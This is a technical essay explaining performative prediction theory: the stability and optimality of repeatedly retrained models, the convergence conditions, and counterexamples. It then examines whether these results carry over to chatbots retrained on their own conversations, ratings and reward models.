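# Do the Stability Results of Performative Prediction Apply to Retrained Language Models?

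## What performative prediction proves about repeated retraining

Performative prediction is a branch of machine-learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data later models learn from. When a bank rates an applicant as risky, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a navigation service reports a clear road, it sends drivers onto that road, which then fills up. The data that the bank or navigation company collects next partly reflects the effect of its own model. The usual remedy is to retrain repeatedly, each time fitting a new model to the newest data and releasing it. Much of the theory concerns whether retraining eventually stops changing the model and, if so, which model it settles on.

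The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in separate work, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, illustrate Simon's argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree. This shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps revising in the light of results would ever reach it.

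Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) took up that second problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, which first appeared in 2020 and founded the field. They proved that retraining reaches a self-consistent model under certain conditions. Whether a chatbot retrained on its own conversations and ratings must also reach one depends first on what those conditions are.

### Stable models and optimal models

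A model here is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are written together as θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one example z. An example usually consists of input features x and an outcome y that the model has to predict. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, assuming that the source of examples is fixed.

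Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a *distribution map*, D(θ): a rule that gives the distribution of examples that results when the developer deploys the model with parameters θ. The average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces is its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ)

Here θ does two jobs. It makes the predictions, and it also shapes the data on which the developer scores them. Retraining deals with only the first job. The developer takes the data that the current model θₜ has produced, treats them as given, and picks the parameters that would have done best on them:

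θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θₜ)

This procedure is called repeated risk minimization, and G is the retraining map. A model θ is *performatively stable* if G(θ) = θ, meaning that retraining on its own data leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data, refitting, and seeing whether the parameters move. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that optimality can't be checked this way, because it depends on the data that every other model would have produced if deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data that come back never contradict the model. A stable model can still perform poorly,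 and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which stable models have the highest possible performative risk.

The distribution map also makes two simplifications. First, it has no memory of earlier models, so, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. Second, it does not specify how long the reaction takes. D(θ) is the distribution after people have finished adjusting, whether that takes hours, as with traffic, or years, as with borrowers who slowly learn what a lender rewards.

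### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Before each toss the forecaster sees a feature x, which is either +1 or −1, and announces a probability of heads equal to 1/2 + θx. The true probability of heads is

1/2 + μx + εθx

where μ is the pull of the feature itself and ε is the strength of the feedback from the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Without any feedback the best parameter would be 0.2, which means a forecast of 70 percent heads when x = +1.

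Suppose the developer deploys θ = 0.2. The forecast itself now adds two percentage points, so the coin lands heads 72 percent of the time when x = +1, and the best fit to the new data is θ = 0.22. Deploying 0.22 raises the frequency to 72.2 percent, and the next fit gives 0.222. The rule behind the sequence 0.2, 0.22, 0.222 is

θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.1 θₜ

and it settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.9, or about 0.2222. At that point the forecast is 72.2 percent and the coin lands heads 72.2 percent of the time. This is the only stable model.

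The optimal model is at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, above the stable model's 0.2222. Its forecast of 75 percent is slightly wrong, since the coin then lands heads 72.5 percent of the time. It still has the lowest risk, because the stronger forecast makes the coin more lopsided and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which gives 0.2020 for the ordinary optimum of 0.2, 0.2006 for the stable model and 0.2000 for the optimal one. These differences are tiny, but a developer who deployed the optimal model would still lose it by retraining, since the first refit would give 0.225 and later ones would approach 0.2222.

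Many examples in this literature have the same form as the coin, θₜ₊₁ = a + bθₜ. Here a is the *stable signal*, the part of the training target that does not depend on the deployed model, and b is the *feedback coefficient*, the amount the next target moves per unit of change in the model. If b is not 1, the rule has a single fixed point at a/(1 − b), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by |b|. The coin has a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so each round adds about one correct digit.

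### The conditions of the theorem

Real models have many parameters and no such simple rule. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues therefore assumes bounds on how much the data change when the model changes and on the shape of the loss.

To bound the response they need a distance between distributions, and they use the earth mover's distance, written W₁. Picture each distribution as a heap of sand spread over the possible examples. The distance is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work means the amount of sand times how far it travels. If each heap sits on a single point, the earth mover's distance is just the distance between the points. A distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if, for any two models θ and θ′,

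W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. In words, a small change to the model can produce only a proportionately small change in the data. In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 turns one toss in a hundred from tails into heads when x = +1 and does the reverse when x = −1. That is work of 0.01, exactly ε times the change.

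The first requirement on the loss is *strong convexity*. As a function of the parameters, the loss on every example must curve upwards in every direction at least as much as a parabola of curvature γ. Formally, the loss at any θ must lie above its tangent at any θ′ by at least (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖². Such a loss has one lowest point and gets steadily steeper away from it.

The other requirement is *joint smoothness*. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes in each parameter, and the developer uses it to decide which way to adjust the model. Joint smoothness with constant β means that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in either the parameters or the example. A tiny difference in the data therefore cannot make the gradient jump.

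All of this combines into one number:

ρ = εβ/γ

If the loss is strongly convex and jointly smooth and the map is ε-sensitive, the theorem (Theorem 3.5 in the paper) says that for any two models

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ ‖θ − θ′‖

and that if ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. For the coin both γ and β equal 2, so ρ = ε = 0.1, which matches the tenfold shrinkage in the sequence above.

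*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that a developer cannot get under the limit by rescaling the model's parameters. Doubling all parameter values halves both the sensitivity ε and the gradient's response to the data, but it also cuts the curvature γ to a quarter, so ρ does not change.

### Why the retraining map contracts

The proof traces how a change in the model affects the data, then the gradient, and finally the next minimizer. This is Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's shorter version, stated slightly informally.

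Under ε-sensitivity, deploying a model θ and deploying a model θ′ produce data distributions that differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ in earth mover's distance.

Any third model, held fixed, has one average gradient on the data that θ produces and another on the data that θ′ produces. Moving an example by one unit changes the model's gradient on that example by at most β, so moving a whole distribution by an average distance d changes the average gradient by at most βd. Here d is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the two average gradients differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

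Let the third model be G(θ′), the best fit to the data of the second world. At a best fit the average gradient is zero, because otherwise a small adjustment would lower the loss. In the first world the average gradient at that same model can then be at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. (If the best fit lies on the edge of the permitted range its gradient need not be zero, and an inequality does the same work.)

Strong convexity turns this small gradient into a small distance. In the first world the bottom of the bowl is at G(θ), and at distance r from the bottom the gradient is at least γr. A gradient of at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖ therefore means that G(θ′) lies close to G(θ):

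γ ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ ‖θ − θ′‖

Dividing by γ gives the bound in the theorem.

When ρ is below 1 the retraining map is a *contraction*: it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. A standard result, Banach's fixed-point theorem, does the rest. Each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the steps die out and the models home in on a limit. There cannot be two stable models, since retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. After t rounds,

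‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

where θ_PS is the stable model.

A traffic example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, reduced here to dry days, shows the size of the effect for ρ = 0.5. Suppose a trip usually takes 20 minutes, and each extra minute in the forecast deters enough drivers to shorten the real trip by half a minute. The developer starts with a bad forecast of 30 minutes and repeatedly replaces the forecast with the trip time it led to.

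| Round | Forecast (min) | Resulting trip (min) | Forecast's distance from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 18.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 20.63 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 20.63 | 19.69 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 19.69 | 20.16 | 0.31 |

After five rounds, about 3 percent of the initial error is left. Because the feedback coefficient is −0.5, the forecasts overshoot on alternating sides but still converge. Someone who saw only the first three releases might well think the system was unstable. Convergence can be much slower when ρ is higher. At ρ = 0.9, the bound allows 59 percent of the error to remain after five rounds, and it takes 33 rounds to guarantee the 3 percent reached in five rounds at ρ = 0.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that no faster rate can be guaranteed for developers who use only the latest round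 of data. Reusing data from earlier rounds can give faster rates.

### Partial updates and finite data

The theorem assumes that the developer finds the exact minimizer each time. A cheaper procedure, *repeated gradient descent*, takes a single downhill step on the current data and then redeploys:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average gradient at θₜ over examples from D(θₜ))

The step size η is a small positive number. With η = 0.25, the coin forecaster goes from 0.2 to 0.21, then to 0.2155, and converges to the same stable value, 0.2222. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence only under a stricter limit on ε than full retraining needs, and they did not settle whether the stricter limit was necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed within the year that it was not. With a suitable step size, repeated gradient descent converges whenever ρ is below 1, but when ρ is 1 or more, it fails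 to converge on some problems whatever the step sizes.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why a gradient step on the current data can still move the model toward the stable point, even though the stable model would produce different data. The gradients on the two datasets differ by at most εβ times the current model's distance from the stable model. The gradient on the stable model's data has a length of at least γ times that distance. So if εβ is smaller than γ, the error is too small to reverse the step's direction, and it shrinks as the model approaches the stable point.

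Real developers also train on samples, not the full distribution. For full retraining on samples, the 2020 result requires ρ below 1/2 and a sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, and it guarantees only that the model ends up within a small distance of the stable one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed both restrictions for gradient methods. If the noise in the gradients is also bounded, their procedure converges for any ρ below 1, even when the developer sees only one new example between updates. The expected squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

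### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that dropping any one of the conditions breaks the convergence guarantee. For each condition, they built a small example in which the others hold but retraining never converges.

The need for strong convexity is surprising, because in ordinary machine learning plain convexity, which allows the loss to have flat stretches or straight sides, is enough to find the best model, only more slowly. Let the loss be βyθ, which is linear in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y equal εθ for the deployed θ. If the deployed θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, which moves the lowest loss to θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, even though there is a stable model at 0. This can happen because, as the last step of the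 proof shows, when γ = 0 even a tiny change in the gradient can move the minimizer a long way.

This failure matters beyond toy problems because it can arise with squared loss and log loss, two of the most common losses in machine learning. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that both are convex but not strongly convex on each single example. An example with many features constrains the parameters only in the direction of its feature vector, and the loss is flat in all other directions. The coin example avoids this problem because it has only one parameter. A developer can add curvature in the flat directions by penalizing large parameters, and the credit-scoring experiments below rely on this penalty.

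The paper's example of a loss with a kink is the sum of two terms. The first decreases as yθ falls to −1 and is constant below that, and the second is a shallow parabola centred on θ = 1. The outcome y is again εθ. If the first term has enough weight, retraining alternates between θ = 2 and θ = −1/(2ε), which is −5 when ε = 0.1.

Retraining can fail to converge when feedback is too strong. Let the loss be (y − θ)² and the outcome be y = 1 + εθ, so that ρ = ε and retraining follows θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ. At ε = 1, every round adds 1 and no stable model exists. At ε = 1.5, there is a stable model at −2, but a developer who starts at 0 gets 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and 13.2, moving away from it faster each round. So a stable model can exist without retraining converging to it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one always exists if the parameters have a bounded range, the loss is convex and continuous, and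 the map is ε-sensitive for some ε, however large. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that above ρ = 1, no efficient method is likely to find one in general.

A larger penalty on the parameters can bring ρ back below 1 by raising γ. (This relies on the version of the theorem in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, where β covers only changes in the data. Under the original joint definition, the penalty would raise β as well.) In the runaway example with ε = 1.5, adding θ² to the loss makes each new model half of the observed outcome. The rule is then θₜ₊₁ = 0.5 + 0.75θₜ, which converges to 2. But when the developer deploys 2, the outcome is 4, so retraining settles on a forecast that is half the actual outcome. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that extra regularization can eliminate desirable equilibria.

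Finally, the map may have no finite sensitivity. Suppose the loss is (y − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 when the forecast θ is at most 1/2 and 0 when it is above 1/2. A developer who deploys 0 observes 1, retrains to 1, observes 0, and retrains to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists, because the best fit to the data is always 0 or 1, and deploying either one makes the other the best fit. Both models in the cycle have a loss of 1, the worst possible, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4. Simon's pencil argument also fails here, because the line from one edge of the square to the other has a break where it would cross the diagonal.

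Such jumps occur wherever somebody acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools, which often offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. They cite evidence from Wisconsin that the likelihood of graduating jumps at that level. The break in the pooled data may be milder than in the toy example, because a small change in the model moves only a few students across the cutoff. Farina and Perdomo also show that stability is still possible in a weaker sense if the developer may randomize across models. In the example above, a half-and-half mixture of the forecast 1/2 and one slightly above it yields equal numbers of zeros and ones, and that mixture can hardly be improved.

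These counterexamples show that the theorem needs its conditions, but a system that violates them can still be stable, because ρ is a worst-case quantity. In the traffic forecast example, changing the feedback coefficient from −0.5 to −1.5 raises ρ to 1.5, and full retraining then overshoots by more each time. Repeated gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 still halves the error at every step, because the drivers' reaction pushes against the forecast and the steps are too small to overshoot.

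In simulations, retraining has also converged where the theory doesn't guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model on 18,357 loan records while applicants adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could adjust only a little and diverged when they could adjust a lot. Repeated gradient descent converged at the lower sensitivities, even though none of the settings they tried met the condition they had proved sufficient. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the same simulator, where convergence is guaranteed only up to a sensitivity of about 0.011. They could still find a stable model at a sensitivity of 100 by retraining until the parameters stopped changing. The simulated applicants follow a formula, so the results are weak evidence of how real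 borrowers would behave, but they show that retraining can converge at sensitivities several thousand times higher than the guarantee covers.

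## How chatbots are retrained, in the terms of the theory

A credit-scoring model returns one number for each applicant, whereas a chatbot returns text that it draws at random from a probability distribution. A chatbot with parameters θ gives each possible answer y a probability πθ(y | x), where x is the conversation so far. The parameters θ are all the weights of a neural network, usually billions of numbers.

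Developers train their chatbots on users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company further trains ChatGPT on the chats of individual users who have not opted out, but by default not on business customers' data. Anthropic reported in its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it trained the model on chats and coding sessions from people who allowed this or who sent feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. Neither company says what share of the training these data make up.

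The data can enter training at several points. A developer first pre-trains a base model to predict text, much of it from the web, and then post-trains it to be a useful assistant. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI post-trains ChatGPT by first fine-tuning the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Conversations and ratings can return as examples to imitate, as judgements that train a reward model, or as live rewards.

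### What a release changes in the log

A record in a chatbot's log consists of a conversation x, an answer y and perhaps a reaction r, such as a thumbs-up. While the model with parameters θ is deployed, the probability of a given record is

(chance that x comes up) × πθ(y | x) × (chance that the user reacts to y with r)

This product is the distribution map D(θ), and a release can change every factor in it. The middle factor is the chatbot itself, so it changes with θ even if no user notices the new version. The first factor changes because x includes the chatbot's own earlier turns, and also if people bring different requests to the new version. The last factor changes if people get used to a style and start to rate it differently. In the bank example, the model affects the data only through what borrowers do, whereas here part of the data is the model's own output.

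### Training on selected conversations

In supervised training, a data point is a pair (x, y) and the loss is −log πθ(y | x), which is small when the model gives the recorded answer a high probability. If the developer trained on every logged answer, then with enough data the best fit would be the current model, because the distribution that best predicts a chatbot's answers is the one that produced them. Every model would therefore be performatively stable.

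The model changes because the filter selects among its answers. Suppose a chatbot answers a question with A or B, half the time each, and 60 percent of the A answers pass the filter but only 40 percent of the B answers. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, so the next model answers A 60 percent of the time, the one after that 69 percent, and the one after that 77 percent.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that such training is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, multiplies the gradient of log πθ(y | x) for each answer by the answer's reward. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones 0, the rejected answers contribute nothing, and the gradient points in the same direction as the one from supervised training on the accepted answers. In their experiments,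 a program accepted only valid solutions to planning puzzles, and the fifth generation of a small model solved more than twice as many puzzles as the original. The program applied the same standard throughout, whereas users' standards may change.

Production systems select training data more elaborately. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's role-play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filters user traffic for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and caps each character at 3 percent of the conversations. For each remaining prompt, it generates several new answers, scores them with a reward model, and keeps the best one if it passes a threshold. Only the prompts therefore come from D(θ), and some of the answers come from a larger model that Meta never deployed.

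The user's next message can also be used as training data. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), each data point consists of a conversation, the model's answer and the user's follow-up. The model tends to answer better when it is given the follow-up, and the method trains it towards those better answers. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) do something similar for food-delivery customer service at Meituan. They first trained their model on selected conversations from the system it was to replace, and have since retrained it on its own failures, cutting each conversation at the first wrong decision. A copy of the model, the teacher, is given a diagnosis and a verified correction, and the model learns to match the teacher's probabilities without being given either. In both methods, the current model helps to produce the training target as well as the answer.

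### Ratings, reward models and the KL penalty

A reward model turns judgements into a score R(x, y) for any answer, including answers nobody has rated. When the judgements are comparisons between two answers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers y₀ to y₁ is

P(y₀ preferred to y₁ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

The formula gives an answer a 50 percent chance of being chosen if the two scores are equal, 73 percent if its score is higher by 1, and 88 percent if it is higher by 2. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Each data point consists of the conversation, the two answers and the judge's choice. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to that choice.

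Some ratings concern a single answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot give to about one message in a thousand. They trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get one. They used its prediction as a reward, together with rewards for helpfulness and safety from models they had trained on expert annotators' judgements. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for Love.

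Once the reward model is ready, the developer optimizes the chatbot against it. A chatbot that changes too much will write answers unlike any that the judges saw, and there the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty* and maximize the average of

R(x, y) − k log [πθ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over conversations x and fresh answers y from the chatbot in training. Here π_ref is a reference model, often the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning, and k is the penalty's weight. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

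The effect of k is easiest to see with two possible answers, A and B. Let q be the reference model's probability of A and p the new chatbot's. Setting the slope of the objective in p to zero gives

log [p / (1 − p)] = log [q / (1 − q)] + (R_A − R_B) / k

With q at 50 percent and a score lead of 1 for A, the best p is 73 percent at k = 1, 88 percent at k = 0.5 and 99.3 percent at k = 0.2. When k is small, a small change in the scores can therefore produce a large change in the chatbot. The penalty also adds curvature in the answer probabilities, since its second derivative in p is k/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4k. But the convergence theorem requires curvature in the parameters.

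*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses a penalty weight k of 0.0001 in simulations of repeated retraining. At the optimum for that weight, a score lead of 0.001 would multiply the odds of an answer by about 22,000. The limited number of training steps therefore probably restrained the chatbot more than the penalty did.

This route has two sets of parameters where the theorem has one. Judgements train the reward model's parameters, φ, and the reward model then trains the chatbot's, θ. Users only ever meet the chatbot, so the distribution map depends on θ alone, and one round runs

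θₜ → D(θₜ) → φₜ₊₁ → θₜ₊₁

The theorem covers rounds that consist of a single fit, with the same loss each time. The loss in the chatbot's fit contains R, which changes from round to round. The whole round can still be a contraction. For example, if the step from θₜ to φₜ₊₁ multiplies differences by at most 3 and the step from φₜ₊₁ to θₜ₊₁ multiplies them by at most 0.2, the round multiplies them by at most 0.6. To use this argument, a developer would have to bound both steps.

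Each round also involves choices that the theory fixes in advance. According to Wolf and colleagues, developers can choose whether to keep comparisons from earlier rounds, whether to combine earlier reward models, and whether to start the new chatbot from the latest version or the original one. Developers also choose the reference model. If they use the same one for every release, it ties all the releases to that model. If they use the latest version each time, it limits how far each release moves from the one before, but not how far the releases move over many rounds. Nie and colleagues use a moving average of initial and intermediate checkpoints, which falls somewhere between these two options.

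### Reinforcement learning on live reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on users' reactions, without paid judges. The model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is higher than the reward for showing nothing only when p exceeds 25 percent.

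A data point here is the state of the code x, the suggestion y and the reward r, and the loss is −r. The update uses the policy gradient:

slope of the average reward = average of r × (gradient of log πθ(y | x))

The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the model that the developer is updating, so Cursor has to deploy each new version to get data for the next step. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply the approach to a coding agent that users instruct in conversation, which is closer to a chatbot.

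Like the theory's repeated gradient descent, this method takes one step on current data and then redeploys the model. But repeated gradient descent treats all the data as given, while the policy gradient accounts for how changing θ would change the suggestions. It takes only the users as given, meaning the code they bring and how readily they accept suggestions. If users did not respond to θ at all, the method would lower the performative risk itself, and so move toward an optimal model (or at least a local optimum), not merely a stable one. Reinforcement learning against a reward model has the same property, with the reward model in place of the users.

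### Other data, human decisions and new base models

In the theory, all the training data comes from D(θₜ), but developers add a great deal of other data. Nie and colleagues mix user traffic with staff and contractor chats, safety examples, tool-use examples, fixes for known faults and the data Meta had used to post-train Llama 3.1. If a share w of the data comes from the deployed chatbot and the rest from fixed sources, the sensitivity of the mixture falls from ε to wε. But some outside sources are not fixed. Corrêa and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web text collected after GPT-3's release, including text that people had generated with GPT-3 and chosen to post.

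Old data also stay in use. Nie and colleagues train each reward model on all comparisons to date. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic may keep chats for five years if the user allows training on them. The next model then depends on several past versions as well as the current one.

People set many of the rules by hand. Anthropic post-trains its models towards a written constitution and pays crowd workers to choose between answers, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. At Meituan, the business rules can change at any time, whatever the model does, and Jiang and colleagues judge each past conversation by the rules in force on its date. If a developer changes the rules, the reward weights or the instructions to judges between rounds, the retraining map G also changes, so a model that was stable under the old map may not be stable under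 the new one.

Not every retrained model is released to the public. OpenAI runs automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small share of users before staff decide whether to launch. Staff can also reverse a launch, as they did within days for a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Jiang and colleagues require a candidate to score at least as well as the deployed version, then compare it online with the system it is replacing and ask a person to approve it. A version that stays in service because its successor failed a test need not be performatively stable, since retraining would still change it. During trials, the logged data comes from two or more models at once.

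In repeated risk minimization, the current model affects the next one only through the data that result from deploying it. A developer who returns to the same base checkpoint each time, as Nie and colleagues do with Llama 3.1 70B, is therefore closer to the theorem than one who keeps adjusting the latest version. Changing the base model makes the theorem harder to apply. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint as Composer 2 but was also training a much larger model from scratch, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. The distance ‖θ − θ′‖ has no meaning between networks of different sizes. Even when the sizes match, reordering a network's internal units changes θ a lot without changing its answers, so comparisons across base models have to use the answer probabilities instead.

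Some developers, including DeepSeek, now train several specialist models and then train a single final model to match them, as Lambert (2026) describes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*.

| Assumption of the convergence theorem | Fact about chatbots that decides whether it holds |
|---|---|
| The data move by at most ε per unit of change in the model | How far prompts, answers and ratings shift after a release, and what share of the training data they make up |
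| The loss is strongly convex with constant γ | How much curvature the loss has in a network's weights, and whether the KL penalty can make up for any that is missing |
| The gradient is smooth with constant β | Whether small changes in text or ratings can cause jumps, for example at a filter's threshold |
| ρ = εβ/γ is below 1 | The size of the three constants together, measured in the same units |
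| Each round fits one model exactly | Whether the combined update of reward model and chatbot contracts, and how far training stops short of the best fit |
| The data depend only on the current model | How long users' habits last, and how much old data developers reuse |
| The loss and the distribution map stay the same | How often developers change reward weights, rules and base models, and how much users change for other reasons |
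| The developer deploys every retrained model | How often tests or people block, alter or withdraw a release |

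## The view that retraining tends to settle

The condition that looks hardest for a chatbot to meet is that the data respond only weakly to the model. Two lines of work from 2026 argue that retraining can settle without this condition. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) allows feedback of any strength but assumes that outcomes depend linearly on the model's predictions and that the model cannot affect some part of those outcomes. Farina and Perdomo assume nothing about how the data respond, but their theorem shows only that a random mixture of models settles.

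### Strong feedback with a penalty

Hardt's running example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The platform gives videos with high predictions more prominent places, and this raises their watch time. If it deploys the predictor f, the average outcome for a video x is

a f\*(x) + b f(x)

Here f\* is the stable signal, such as the quality of the video, a is its strength (above zero), and b is the feedback coefficient. The developer fits each new model with squared loss plus a penalty on large predictions, which means minimizing the average of

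(f(x) − y)² + δ f(x)²

over the data that the current model fₜ has produced. The developer chooses δ.

If f can take any value at each x, the developer can solve this one video at a time. Let v be the prediction for a video and m its average outcome. Up to a constant, the quantity to minimize is (v − m)² + δv². Its slope, 2(v − m) + 2δv, is zero at v = m/(1 + δ). Since m = a f\*(x) + b fₜ(x), the next model is

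fₜ₊₁ = (a f\* + b fₜ) / (1 + δ)

This has a fixed point at a f\*/(1 + δ − b), and each round multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point if and only if |b| is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is.

A release may also change how often each input comes up, for instance by attracting a different audience. In the classical theorem, such shifts count towards the sensitivity. Here they do no harm as long as no input disappears, because they change each video's weight in the average but not the best prediction for it. That would be useful for chatbots, whose users bring new requests to each version. But it depends on the model being flexible enough to fit every input separately. If a model had to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others, its predictions would change with the mix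 of inputs.

The derivation also assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum. Hardt relaxes both assumptions for linear models with squared loss, where the developer may take a single gradient step on a single example before redeploying. This procedure converges if b is below 1 + δ, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the inputs vary in every direction of the feature space. b needs no lower limit because small steps do not overshoot. There is no such result for a deep network.

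### Which point retraining reaches

If a = 1 and b = 3, the model influences the outcome three times as strongly as the signal does. Without a penalty, a developer who starts from zero gets f\*, 4f\*, 13f\* and 40f\*, and the predictions grow without bound. Hardt suggests δ = 2b as a safe choice, which is 6 here. With that penalty, the same start gives 0.143f\*, 0.204f\*, 0.230f\* and 0.242f\*. The predictions settle at 0.25f\*, and their distance from it falls to 3/7 of its previous value each round.

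| Penalty δ | Gap multiplied each round by | Model at the limit | Average outcome at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | none | none |
| 2.5 | 0.86 | 2 f\* | 7 f\* |
| 3 | 0.75 | f\* | 4 f\* |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.25 f\* | 1.75 f\* |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.036 f\* | 1.11 f\* |

The average outcome at the limit is always 1 + δ times the prediction. At δ = 6, the settled model predicts one-seventh of the average outcome. Further retraining will not correct this, because the penalty reintroduces the error each time.

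The unpenalized problem does have a stable point, at a f\*/(1 − b) = −0.5f\*. If watch time is measured relative to the average, and a good video has a signal of +4 minutes and a poor one −4, the stable model predicts −2 for the good video and +2 for the poor one. If the platform deploys this model, the good video's watch time is 4 + 3 × (−2) = −2 minutes, as predicted. The only self-consistent model therefore ranks the videos backwards. Retraining would never reach it, since the distance to it triples each round. The penalized model predicts +1 and −1, while the outcomes are +7 and −7. Its predictions are far off, but it ranks the better video first.

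Unlike the limit in the classical theorem, the limit of retraining when b is above 1 depends on the developer's choice of δ and is not performatively stable for the loss that the developer started with. Hardt accepts this, and concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. A ranking is enough for some purposes. For example, if f is a reward model, dividing all its score differences by four has the same effect on the chatbot as quadrupling the weight k of the KL penalty, so the developer can undo it by lowering k.

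The ranking is sure to stay correct only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and no feedback, and another has a signal of 0.8 and a feedback coefficient of 3. With δ = 6, the predictions settle at 1/7 = 0.14 and 0.8/4 = 0.20, so the worse video ranks first. Raising δ to 60 restores the right order, but the predictions are then 0.016 and 0.014, so small and close together that noise in real data could easily hide the difference.

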